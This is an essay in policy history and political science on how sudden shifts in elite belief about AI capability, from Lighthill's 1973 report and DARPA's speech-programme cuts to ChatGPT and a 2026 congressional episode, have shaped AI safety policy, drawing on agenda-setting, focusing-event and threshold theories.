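# Sudden changes in elite belief about AI capability and their effect on AI safety policy

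## The question and the five episodes

Several times since 1970, the people who fund, build and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have quickly changed their minds about what it can do. In Britain in the early 1970s and in the United States in the late 1980s, confidence in the field fell and funders cut their support. Confidence rose around 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. It rose again after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and once more in 2026.

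Efforts to prevent serious harm from AI have not consistently followed these changes. After ChatGPT, several governments set up institutes to study the risks of advanced models, which Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, counts as the main success of those years. Washington had no similar response to AlphaGo's victory. Seven months after it, the White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy". By 2026, belief in AI's power was also adding to pressure for fewer rules. Basu (2026) reports in *Washington's AI paralysis* that President Donald Trump said "Whoever wins AI wins" and wanted the country to build quickly and regulate lightly. The question is why a higher opinion of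 AI among powerful people has been accompanied sometimes by more safety policy, sometimes by hardly any, and sometimes by resistance to it.

### Terms

An *elite* here consists of people whose beliefs can directly affect funding or law: officials, legislators, major funders, leading scientists and heads of AI companies. One example is the members of Britain's Science Research Council, the public body that judged research grant applications in the early 1970s. A *capability belief* is what someone thinks AI can do now or will soon be able to do, not how dangerous they think it is. For example, in 2016 the National Science and Technology Council agreed with private-sector experts that "General AI", a system at least as able as a person across the full range of mental tasks, was at least decades away.

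A *belief shift* is a change across an elite, within about a year, in how capable its members believe AI is. The shift is upward if they come to think AI is more capable and downward if they come to think it is less so. For example, it would be an upward shift if most members of a legislature's science committee thought in January that AI could not write working software, and by December thought that it could. *Safety policy* means public or private money, rules and institutions meant to prevent serious harm from AI, including loss of human control. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes an example, a bill from the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu that would make developers build a human-operated "kill switch" into AI systems. The term excludes AI spending for other purposes, such as a grant for a better robot arm.

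A *policy window* is a limited period in which a previously stalled proposal has a real chance of adoption. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit the AI company Anthropic, alarmed Congress by writing that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Eight days later, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for Congress to act before the November midterm elections was "essentially shut". They meant partly that Congress had run out of time. Political scientists use the term more strictly, for a moment when attention, a workable proposal and a willing government coincide.

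### Capable, dangerous, and a matter for government

People arguing about AI often mix up three beliefs: that it is capable, that it is dangerous, and that government should act. People can hold one without the others, and they did so even when there was little AI. In 1972 Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, polled 67 British and American computer scientists. He asked when machines would reach human level and how great the risk was that they would eventually take over human affairs. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie 1973) reported the results. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, almost all respondents thought human-level machines were at least twenty years away, but they disagreed about the danger. About half of those who answered the takeover question called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

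Basu's account of a single week in Washington in September 2026 shows that a person could hold one of these beliefs without the others. Trump thought AI decisive for national power but dismissed the safety warnings as being about "things that won't happen". He may have meant that AI will never be able to do what the warnings describe, which would be a belief about capability, but the remark is too short to tell. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, told the companies that if they were truly worried they could slow themselves down. His argument was about the role of government, and someone who thought the danger real could make it too. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said he would call members back to vote "if we had the solution", but warned against passing rules that Congress did not yet understand. Mike Rogers, a Republican candidate for the Senate and an ally of Trump, accepted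 all of these beliefs after a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, convinced him that development must slow so that government could catch up.

Lawmakers can also support a measure without the fear that is supposed to motivate them. Solender quotes an unnamed senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong but still favoured a special committee on AI, partly because it would spare the lawmaker's own staff the work of learning about the subject.

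The 2016 White House document separates danger from action most sharply. The National Science and Technology Council argued that the right near- and medium-term policies were almost exactly the same whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified. It said government should deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and fund research on longer-term ones. If that is correct, even a large change in beliefs about danger should change policy little. But the argument depends on a belief about how soon capabilities will advance. John Holdren and Megan Smith, who signed the covering letter, thought broadly human-level machines very unlikely within twenty years, and with that much time it makes sense to practise on small problems first. Someone who expects such machines in three years has less reason to accept this argument.

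Beliefs about AI capability therefore deserve separate attention. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, argues that safety and security policy should respond to demonstrated capability. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a problem as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone sells it, whereas policy on jobs can wait for measurable changes in wages or employment. The review also notes that one demonstration may raise security concerns and redirect investment at the same time, so an upward shift in belief can strengthen both the case for caution and the case for faster development. American policy focused early on the economic and geopolitical implications of AI. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 federal AI documents from 2016 to 2020 and found that the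 overwhelming majority of the events and indicators they cited concerned economic benefits or rivalry with other countries.

### From an event to a lasting measure

The usual account of how belief becomes policy has six stages:

event → changed belief → attention → policy window → adopted measure → lasting measure

It is a reasonable account, and it can break at any link.

The event need not be a technical breakthrough. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of public discussion about ChatGPT, proposes that product launches, public prototypes and chief executives' presentations can be focusing events, meaning sudden, visible events that draw attention to a problem. Coxon's resignation was even further removed from a laboratory result. Such events persuade some people but make others more resistant. The senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong added that people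 who arrive with extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

The belief then has to spread to the people who control the agenda, the short list of problems that decision-makers are giving serious attention. Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action after Coxon's post, but Solender found no sign that Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, considered the matter urgent. The House had four working days left before a six-week recess, and many Democrats were already talking about what they would do in 2027 if they won.

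A policy window needs more than high attention to a problem. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), it also needs a viable solution and policymakers with both the motive and the opportunity to choose it. Attention tends to jump to another problem before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, so the solution usually has to exist beforehand, and most windows close unused. The Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows* therefore advises campaigners that policy entrepreneurs, the people who invest time and reputation in attaching a prepared proposal to a problem, need to have the proposal ready before a window opens. In September 2026 Congress had several proposals, from the kill switch to an outright ban on superintelligence, but had not agreed on any of them.

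Rival proposals can also take advantage of an open policy window. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute after the midterms, Londono (2026) argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* that there was a good opening for light regulation, because members of the incoming Congress wanted strict regulation but faced a presidential veto. A veto is one of many ways a proposal can fail after reaching the agenda. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to pass a different kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats, because he thought any other AI bill was impossible before the elections. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, takes up the general problem in the study of government of why some ideas reach the agenda and go no further.

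The last link gets too little attention. In December 2024 Leicht reviewed two years of work by organisations concerned with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and found both outright failures and "precarious achievements". The clearest example of a precarious achievement was President Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety. Agencies were acting on it, but Leicht thought it was in peril because its supporters had not protected it from party politics. Trump revoked it in January 2025. Anyone who had measured success in 2023 by counting adopted measures would have counted the order as a success.

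Policy efforts can also fail when people are convinced of the danger. In *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, written soon after ChatGPT's release, Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, describes points at which concern about extreme risk rises enough among a relevant group to make strong measures possible, but not inevitable. Institutions may be too slow. Two countries may each want limits on AI but distrust each other too much to agree on them. People who recognize how dangerous AI could be may also see how much they stand to gain from it, and decide to take the risk. Guest also points out that the relevant group depends on the measure. An agreement between companies may need only their leaders, while national regulation needs people in government and perhaps the public.

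The stages also don't always come in order. In 1973 the Science Research Council published a critical survey of AI by the mathematician James Lighthill, and many histories treat it as the event that turned British opinion against the field. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer. If some council officials already had doubts about AI, the survey was partly a result of the change in opinion it is supposed to have caused.

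### The five episodes

The dates below take in both the shift and its aftermath, which is why some of them run well past a year.

| Episode | Direction of the shift | Elite concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | Down | Britain's Science Research Council and its scientific advisers |
| Late 1980s | Down | Managers of US military research money; companies that had bought AI systems |
| 2014 to 2017 | Up | AI researchers, technology executives and private donors; US officials much less |
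| 2022 to 2025 | Up | Ministers, legislators and AI company heads in the United States, Britain and the European Union |
| 2026 | Up | Members of the US Congress; leading AI researchers and company heads |

The 2026 row is the hardest to classify. Coxon and several Anthropic employees presented Congress with a claim about danger. That claim implies a belief about capability, since AI that could cause human extinction "in the next few years", as one of them wrote, would have to be very capable very soon. Members of Congress may have taken in that belief, or only the alarm.

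The two early collapses need a different caution. They concern money for AI itself. No organised field of AI safety existed in 1973 or 1988, so there was no safety budget to cut and no safety regulator to weaken. Even the loss of faith in AI was not purely a judgement of what machines could do. Lighthill (1973), in *Artificial Intelligence*, begins from an administrative fact, the growing number of applications reaching the council. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) summarises the verdict: computers had brought real gains in factory automation and had helped psychology and neurology, while "pure" research into AI had little to recommend it. Agar traces this to a principle that Lighthill held throughout a long career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. (Historians dispute whether the British cuts deserve the name "AI winter", a period of sharply reduced funding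 and interest.)

We have to look for any effect on safety in smaller traces, such as a meeting that changed its subject or a follow-up that never took place. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) describes some. In April 1971 Michie planned a meeting solely about the threats from machine intelligence. By the time it took place, in June 1972 at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como, its scope had widened to social implications, including benefits. The small group of researchers and industry figures listed loss of control over systems too complex to understand, and "international cut-throat competition", among the risks. They signed a conclusion that the technology needed more time to develop, but made no commitments. Michie knew by then that Lighthill's report was about to endanger the Edinburgh work, and Powell suggests that the threat to funding influenced the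 change in scope. The dates fit, but the evidence is circumstantial, and evidence about safety from so long ago is unlikely to get much firmer.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Archives are the best source for motives, because people write to colleagues what they would not print. Archives show, for example, that the council steered Lighthill, whose published survey looked independent. But they omit some people. Jean Hayes Michie, a psychologist, attended the Serbelloni meeting, and her husband insisted that she was a full member. The surviving outline of the discussion leaves her out, so Powell cannot tell what she contributed.

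Grant records give the date and size of a payment, but the donor's stated purpose may not be the real one. Official acts show what a government bound itself to do, and official statements are weaker evidence. Schiff found that broad statements about ethics in the federal documents often failed to become specific policies, so a count of how often officials mention a risk will overstate what they did about it.

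Most of what is known about 2026 comes from news reports. These are quick and close to the people involved, but they rely heavily on anonymous sources and on the people who are most excited at the time. For example, the headline of Solender's article describes a Congress gripped by panic, but its second paragraph describes congressional leaders showing "little apparent urgency".

Surveys can establish how widely people hold a belief, provided the question is clear and the right people answer. In a poll discussed on the blog Slate Star Codex, Katja Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 AI researchers and received 352 replies. On average, respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2062. Grace's team also asked when machines could take over every occupation, so the blog calls the 2062 date a bit misleading on its own. An apparent shift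 in belief between two polls may reflect only a change in wording. Experiments avoid some of this by giving randomly chosen people different information and comparing their answers, but senators rarely take part in them.

Theories of how governments set priorities predict when change is likely, but they need to be tested against cases. Scenarios, which are worked-out stories of how events might unfold, can expose a plan that would fail if an opportunity to change policy arose tomorrow, but they are not evidence that one will arise. It is hard to establish cause from any of these sources, because there are only five episodes and we can't observe what would have happened in 2023 without ChatGPT. The most useful evidence is often a document dated before the event that shows what someone intended to do, compared with what they did afterwards.

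## What theory predicts about sudden changes of belief

Political scientists have long studied why governments act on some problems and ignore others that look just as serious. Most of this work is about health care, transport, floods, oil spills and shootings, and little of it is about AI, so it applies to AI only as far as AI resembles those cases.

### Kingdon's three streams

The best-known account is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon interviewed more than 240 people involved in federal policy, mainly on transport and health, according to Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*. He started from the "garbage can model", a theory of decision-making in universities in which problems and solutions pile up separately and sometimes become attached because they are around at the same time. *Multiple Streams and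 Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes Kingdon's framework as an explanation of policymaking when there is more than one way to think about the same problem. AI is such a case, because officials can see a program that writes software as a security threat, a benefit to business or a lead over China.

Kingdon describes three streams of activity. In the problem stream, people try to convince officials that some condition needs government action by pointing to statistics, the results of existing programmes or focusing events such as disasters. In the policy stream, specialists circulate and revise proposals, often for years. Most proposals are dropped, and those that remain tend to be technically workable, affordable and compatible with the values of the people who must approve them. The politics stream consists of the national mood, pressure from interest groups and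 who holds office. Each stream runs mostly on its own. Specialists draft proposals without waiting for a disaster, and elections take place whether or not anyone has a good proposal.

A window opens when something changes in the problem or politics stream, such as an accident or a new government. A policy entrepreneur then tells politicians who have some reason to agree that an existing proposal would solve the problem. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, gives the USA Patriot Act as a model case. Congress passed it within seven weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the American right had wanted many of its provisions for years. The commission that investigated the attacks was set up more than a year after they happened and reported in 2004.

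Kingdon gives five reasons why windows close:

- Officials feel they have dealt with the problem, because they have passed a law or made a decision.
- Advocates fail to get action and stop spending time and reputation on the attempt.
- The event that opened the window drops out of the news.
- The people in office change.
- Nobody has a workable proposal to offer.

Signé adds a variant of the last reason, in which a proposal exists but the window closes before there is enough evidence for it. A window can close for any of these reasons while everyone still believes in the problem. Even a weak law can close it, if officials feel they have dealt with the problem.

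A shift in capability belief acts mainly on the problem stream. It supplies neither a bill nor a majority to pass one.

### Schiff's test on American AI policy

Schiff used Kingdon's framework to analyse the 63 federal AI documents. They came from the government's collection on AI.gov and included strategies, technical reports, budget papers and requests for information. Schiff labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs across about 2,300 pages by the problems, solutions, events and statistics they mentioned, then weighted the results so that long documents did not dominate. Schiff classed concerns such as economic growth, technical progress and national rivalry as "traditional", and concerns such as discrimination and human rights as "transformative".

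Nearly 96% of the focusing events in the documents were traditional. Only ten documents mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest, although the press had covered wrongful arrests and crashes of self-driving cars. The documents did mention victories at board games, such as AlphaGo's, but as signs of progress. Schiff quotes as typical a 2019 intelligence document that gives chess and Go as examples of AI going beyond what people can achieve. The most common "problem" in the collection was the need to realize AI's benefits.

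Ethics came up in 57 documents and innovation in 59, but innovation was the dominant theme in 40 and ethics in 12. Officials often valued ethics for its usefulness, for instance in building public trust, which they expected to speed up adoption.

Two of Schiff's explanations come from Kingdon's tests for whether a proposal survives: technical feasibility and value acceptability. On feasibility, the government's standards agency reported in 2019 broad agreement that ethics should shape AI standards, but doubted that there was yet enough scientific basis for such standards. On values, policymakers may have found strict precautionary regulation too far from American habits. Schiff also suspects that general commitments narrowed when individual agencies took them up. The road-safety agency could take on the safety of self-driving cars because that resembled its usual work, unlike reducing inequality.

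Schiff did all the labelling alone, and the documents come almost entirely from the executive branch, so they leave out lobbying, private meetings and most of what Congress did. The categories also fit safety policy badly. Schiff counted expert warnings as traditional events, though warnings like those of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appeared. Mentions of artificial general intelligence as a problem are a better measure of official interest in extreme risk. There were fewer than 63, too few for it to make Schiff's final list of sixteen problems, which had 4,689 mentions in total.

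### Bursts, cycles and disasters

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), try to explain why policy in most fields barely changes for years and then changes a great deal at once. A small group of officials, legislators and companies usually controls a field, helped by the field's good public image. When that image turns bad, other committees and agencies claim a role, critics find new places to be heard, and each change makes the next more likely. The theory, known as punctuated equilibrium, predicts many tiny policy changes, a few enormous ones and not many of moderate size.

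A famous event can also get too much credit for a change. As Birkland recounts, Baumgartner and Jones found that the group controlling American nuclear policy had collapsed by 1974. They also found that civilian nuclear power was effectively dead before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, which many people think destroyed the industry. Lighthill's report on British AI may have received too much credit in the same way.

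*Up and Down with Ecology* (Anthony Downs, 1972) describes a cycle of public attention that begins with a problem only specialists know about. The public discovers the problem, becomes alarmed, and is enthusiastic about solving it quickly. Then people learn what a solution would cost and who would pay. Interest declines, another problem takes over, and the old one gets little attention for a long time, apart from occasional revivals. Downs's distinctive prediction is that attention will fall even if nobody has solved the problem. If so, opponents of a measure may be able to wait for interest to fade instead of winning the argument.

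Kingdon counted powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences as focusing events. Thomas Birkland narrowed the definition so that researchers could test the idea. His focusing events are sudden and rare, do harm or suggest that greater harm is possible, affect a particular place or community, and become known to the public and to policymakers at the same time. He predicts that explanations and proposals will multiply just after the event, then narrow to the few that existing institutions can act on. After the 1999 shootings at Columbine High School, people blamed guns, video games, lax parents and underfunded schools. Congress settled on harsher penalties and money for school security and violence prevention, which were among the few things it could easily legislate.

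AlphaGo's victory and the release of ChatGPT did no visible harm, so they count as focusing events only under a looser definition than this one. An event without victims is easier to reinterpret. After Three Mile Island, which did no visible damage, the nuclear industry went to Congress to argue that its safety systems had worked. Supporters of AI can present an impressive demonstration as good news at least as easily.

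The disasters Birkland studies differ widely in their effect on law. Birkland's *After Disaster* reports that the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress, while Three Mile Island had less concrete results. Laws can also take years to follow. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* lists a 1977 earthquake act that addressed concerns raised by earthquakes in Alaska in 1964 and California in 1971. A new law also doesn't mean that anyone has learned from the disaster. Birkland's *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* sorts official responses into five patterns, and a careful investigation leads to a matching change in policy in only one of them.

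Broader counts suggest that disasters often fail to produce reform. Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold (2024), in *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?*, identified 13 major floods in Switzerland between 1848 and 2020 and found that three, in 1868, 1987 and 2005, contributed to a fundamental change in flood policy. Those three did the most economic damage, but only the 2005 flood received much attention from newspapers and parliament. The presence of a group that already wanted the change mattered more. Before the 1868 flood, for example, the Swiss Forestry Association had been linking floods to deforestation. Three policy changes are too few to separate these causes with confidence.

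Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, compared 85 countries over eight years. Countries whose disasters were more frequent or more severe than their own past average generally did not improve their disaster policies more than other countries did. The governments scored their own progress, which weakens the result, but the result held across several measures of severity. *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?* examines five disasters, including *Exxon Valdez* and Three Mile Island, and similarly finds that members of the US House of Representatives were on average less likely to vote for the bills connected with them.

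### Why opinion can move all at once

These theories don't fully explain why people who have heard the same arguments for years start saying the same thing in the same week. The sociologist Mark Granovetter offered a simple mechanism in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Many people will act only after enough others have, and a person's threshold is the number of others they need to see act first.

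Suppose ten legislators all privately believe that AI will soon outperform people at most work, but don't want to look foolish by saying so. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must speak out before he or she will, and the thresholds run from 0 to 9. The legislator with threshold 0 speaks first, which prompts the one with threshold 1. Two have now spoken, so the one with threshold 2 joins them, and so on until all ten have spoken.

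If the legislator who needed to see one colleague speak instead needs to see two, the thresholds become 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first legislator still speaks, but the cascade stops there because everyone else needs to see at least two colleagues speak first.

| Number who have spoken | Number willing to speak, original group | Number willing to speak, changed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
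| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |

A cascade stops when the number of people who have spoken is not enough to prompt anyone else. That happens at ten speakers in the original group and at one in the changed group, although the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6 and nobody's belief about AI has changed. A reporter would find a whole legislature alarmed in the first case and only one member alarmed in the second. But the changed group is easy to set off, because if any of the nine silent members speaks up for some private reason, anyone waiting for two speakers joins in, and the rest follow.

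Public letters have the same weakness as evidence of belief. A list of signatures shows who was willing to sign given who else had signed or was likely to. Some firmly convinced researchers may not sign because they fear how their employer would react, while others who are only half convinced may sign because respected colleagues have. If a second letter attracts ten times as many names as the first, conviction may have spread, or the first letter may have made signing safe. Organisers who recruit famous names before publication supply the early signatures that cautious people wait for. What Guest calls a risk awareness moment may therefore consist partly of people finding out what their colleagues already thought.

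The mechanism also applies when confidence falls. A funder may defend a struggling field until enough colleagues have stopped defending it. But legislators don't weigh all colleagues equally, and a party leader may count for more than twenty others. Thresholds are also hard to measure in advance, although experiments can test how legislators respond to new information.

### Too early or too late

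Even if a belief shift gives governments a chance to act, they may not know enough to use it well. David Collingridge described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody can foresee its harms then. By the time the harms are plain, industries, habits and investments have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. In Collingridge's example, an early British royal commission thought the most serious problem with the motor car was the dust it raised from untarred roads.

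People use this dilemma to argue both for and against waiting. Those who would wait can say that early rules will target the wrong problems. Speaker Johnson argued along these lines in 2026 when he warned against rules that Congress did not yet understand. Those who would act now can reply that understanding may come too late to be much use, and that a harm such as loss of human control could not be corrected afterwards. Collingridge himself advised choosing decisions that are easy to reverse and keeping the technology open to correction. That advice supports reporting duties, outside testing and the ability to shut a system down more than it supports detailed permanent rules or doing nothing.

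A belief shift helps with only half of the dilemma, because it may give officials a better idea of what AI can do but doesn't make AI easier to control. If the shift comes from a product that millions of people have already adopted, officials learn what AI can do just as it becomes entrenched.

### Four predictions

If these theories apply to AI, the five episodes should bear out four predictions.

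Kingdon's theory implies that proposals written before a shift are more likely to be adopted than those written in response to it. Dated drafts can be used to test this. Because almost every idea has some precursor, a draft should count only if it contains the main mechanism of the later measure, such as a licence or a testing requirement, and not just a similar worry. The prediction fails if the important measures adopted after ChatGPT were new.

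An upward shift should also help people who want faster development. Baumgartner and Jones distinguish between critical and enthusiastic attention. Critical attention tends to break up the group in control, while enthusiastic attention leads governments to build institutions that promote the new industry, such as the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had a mandate to promote civilian nuclear power. Schiff found that officials saw unrealized benefits as AI's leading problem, which suggests that they were already more enthusiastic than critical. If safety measures followed an upward shift but subsidies, military budgets and resistance to regulation did not change, that would count against the prediction.

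Policy windows can close while belief in AI's capability is still rising, because other factors can close them. Kingdon lists fatigue, elections, the news and the feeling of having done enough, and Downs adds the discovery of costs. To test this prediction, researchers have to measure belief and legislative opportunity separately, and the prediction is wrong if the two always rise and fall together.

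Downs expected institutions to outlast the attention that created them, because a new agency or programme has staff, a budget and duties that continue after the public has moved on. Birkland describes an exception. In 1997 the US Federal Emergency Management Agency started Project Impact, which helped communities prepare for disasters. President George W. Bush's administration ended it in 2001, although supporters credited it with limiting the damage from an earthquake in Seattle that year. Birkland argues that the programme was fairly easy to end, partly because the agency's director had created it without a mandate from Congress and few local champions fought for it. Biden's executive order on AI was vulnerable in the same way. Downs's prediction is therefore more plausible for institutions that rest on a statute. Even those may survive without mattering much. For example, a 1988 law provided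 grants for reducing future disaster damage, but between 1988 and mid-1996 they came to less than 2% of spending on general disaster relief.

### The problem of hindsight

The main criticism of this body of theory is that researchers often identify windows only after someone has used them. If the evidence for a window is that policy changed, the claim that policy changes when a window opens can never be proved wrong. Missed windows also leave little evidence, so the published cases make success look easier than it is. *Foreign policy entrepreneurs, policy windows, and 'pragmatic engagement'*, a study of the Obama administration's 2009 change of policy towards Myanmar, argues that windows vary in size and may be harder to exploit than the success stories indicate.

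Birkland concedes much of this and calls the theory of focusing events "entirely retrodictive", because nobody can tell how much an event focused attention until its effects appear. The studies' definitions have the same problem. Glaus and colleagues count a flood as a focusing event only if it led to major change, so calling a flood a focusing event cannot explain the change.

Birkland replies that someone who knows both the event and the people who work on the issue can still make useful predictions, such as that the number of proposals will grow and then shrink. A stronger reply is to choose the events before looking at the results. Glaus and colleagues selected their 13 floods this way, by size and damage, regardless of how they later labelled them, and Nohrstedt and colleagues did the same across 85 countries. For AI, this means recording which proposals were ready, who held office and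 who wanted change before each shift, and including shifts that led to no policy change. Researchers who work this way have found that shocks change policy much less often than the famous cases suggest.

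## What the archives show about the early 1970s

### Lighthill's commission

In the 1960s a large grant from Britain's Science Research Council helped Donald Michie set up a department of machine intelligence at Edinburgh. By the early 1970s the council doubted that AI research was delivering what researchers had promised, and the two main centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, both wanted expensive American computers. The Edinburgh department was also breaking up, according to the Royal Society. The psychologist Richard Gregory, who had done much of its administration, left in 1970. His colleagues quarrelled over who should take on that work and who could use the computers. The university considered giving a separate department to the group led by Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had turned to studying the mind.

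In September 1971 the council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill for advice. Lighthill was an authority on fluid dynamics but not an expert on AI. The Centre for Scientific Archives' *LIGHTHILL, (Michael) James*, a catalogue of his papers, quotes Flowers's request for an appreciation of AI, "its achievements, its practitioners, its promise and its needs". Lighthill agreed to describe how the field looked to a lay person after two months of reading and talking to researchers. He charged £491.40 for thirty-nine days' work, according to a bill Agar found in the same papers.

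Lighthill divided AI research into automation, computer studies of the brain, and robot building, which was supposed to link the other two. He had a low opinion of the robot work, and without it the other two did not form a single field, so he doubted "the whole concept of AI as an integrated field of research".

Lighthill's reasoning was partly technical. Suppose a program has ten options at every step of a problem. Looking six steps ahead means examining a million sequences, and looking seven steps ahead means examining ten million, so a computer ten times faster can look only one step further. Lighthill thought this "combinatorial explosion" explained why even programs that prove mathematical theorems, which he classed with automation, had fallen short of hopes. When programs did succeed, he gave much of the credit to the established discipline whose knowledge they used.

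Michie also called the combinatorial explosion the natural enemy of AI researchers, but thought they had found a way to fight it. One of his examples was DENDRAL, a Stanford program that works out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. One compound had 11,428,365 possible structures. DENDRAL's stored knowledge of chemistry cut them to 22,366, and one more kind of measurement left a single candidate. On Lighthill's view, this was a success for chemistry, but Michie took it as a step towards a general theory of how knowledge can replace search. The two men largely agreed about what programs could do in 1972, but disagreed about whether the results amounted to a field with a future. Michie wrote that complete "working models" of an intelligent system, at the most primitive level, seemed not very far off.

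The council published the survey and four replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland et al., 1973). Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with Lighthill, as did Michie's colleague Longuet-Higgins. Longuet-Higgins valued AI mainly for what it could reveal about human thought, and coined the term "cognitive science" for such work. Michie defended the Edinburgh research and asked for more money for computers.

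### Did the survey change anyone's mind?

The Royal Society calls the effect of the survey "seismic" and reports that money for basic AI research in Britain soon dried up, but gives no figures. Whether Lighthill caused this depends on what the council wanted before he began. Agar found that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, which suggests that officials already leaned towards a sceptical answer. The historian Thomas Haigh, drawing on Agar, writes in the Communications of the ACM column *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* that the specific purpose of the commission was to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. This is a stronger claim than Agar's, because officials can hint at the answer they expect without having decided what they will do if they get a different one.

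Later events fit the idea that the council's problem was partly with one department. In 1982 Lighthill wrote to the mathematician John Kingman that the changes following his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" while Michie "moved to the sidelines". Lighthill had every reason to describe the outcome kindly, but he was taking credit for reorganising a laboratory, which would be surprising if his report had ended the field. In the same year Needham, who had supported Lighthill in 1973, and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a significant upgrade in staff and facilities at Edinburgh.

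The survey therefore seems mostly to have confirmed doubts that the council already had. It gave officials an eminent outsider's reasons for refusing a costly request from a quarrelsome department. Before saying that it caused a shift in belief, we would want to find a council member who thought well of AI in 1971 and changed his mind on reading Lighthill, and neither Haigh nor the Royal Society identifies one. The survey may have had more influence on people further from the council, who did not know how it had come about.

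### The Mansfield amendment

In the United States, most public money for AI came from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). Historians disagree about when Congress tied this money to military needs. Haigh dates the legislation to 1973, while the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, dates it to 1969.

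In section 203 of *Public Law 91-121*, dated November 19, 1969, the U.S. Congress barred the Pentagon from spending money authorised by that act on any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". This provision is the Mansfield amendment, named after Senator Mike Mansfield, so the 1973 date for it is wrong.

The correct date puts the amendment almost two years before Flowers wrote to Lighthill, so Lighthill cannot have prompted it. Nor did a low opinion of AI. The rule covered all military research, and Congress passed it during the Vietnam War, when many people worried about the armed forces' influence over universities. It was also narrower than its reputation suggests, since it applied to one year's authorised funds. A year later, *Public Law 91-441* (1970) set a softer test for paying contractors' independent research costs,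 requiring only a "potential relationship" to a military function.

ARPA's own managers did more to change conditions in the laboratories. In 1969 Lawrence Roberts took over the agency's computing office and gave AI a formal programme with its own budget line. That made the spending visible to the Pentagon and Congress, and Roberts and his successors had to defend it as useful to the military. According to the National Research Council, researchers began to feel constrained by demands for interim reports and tangible results.

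Lighthill's survey added to this pressure, though people who were there disagree about how much. It raised questions in Washington, and the Pentagon set up a panel that included leading AI researchers to assess ARPA's programme. The panel asked some of the same questions as Lighthill. Its findings reached George Heilmeier, a defence research official who later became ARPA's director, and the agency moved money out of robotics and into work with a definite military purpose. SRI, the California institute that had built the robot Shakey, suffered most because it had committed heavily to robots. Saul Amarel, a leading American AI researcher, later said that Lighthill's report "didn't affect this country".

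### The end of the speech programme

ARPA's best-known cut of the decade was to speech research. Roberts started the Speech Understanding Research programme in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, whose chairman thought it impossible to make a computer understand speech. Roberts wanted a system that could understand anyone using a 10,000-word vocabulary. His advisers reduced the goal to 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to follow this with a second five-year project.

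At the end of the five years, HARPY, a system built at Carnegie Mellon University, came closest to the goal and may have exceeded it. But those involved had not fully agreed at the start on how to test the systems, and some of ARPA's managers concluded that the programme had failed. The agency did not fund the second project and did not support speech research on a large scale again until 1984. J.C.R. Licklider, who had led ARPA's computing office, thought the programme had met its main objectives but had not produced a conspicuously good device.

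This looks more like a real change in belief about AI capability than the Mansfield amendment does, because the managers were judging what machines could do. They may have been wrong, since the founders of Dragon Systems had developed their method at Carnegie Mellon as part of the programme, and by the late 1990s their company sold the leading commercial speech-recognition program. If both sides had agreed on a clear test in 1971, they could have avoided an argument about whether the funding had achieved anything.

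### Was there an AI winter in the 1970s?

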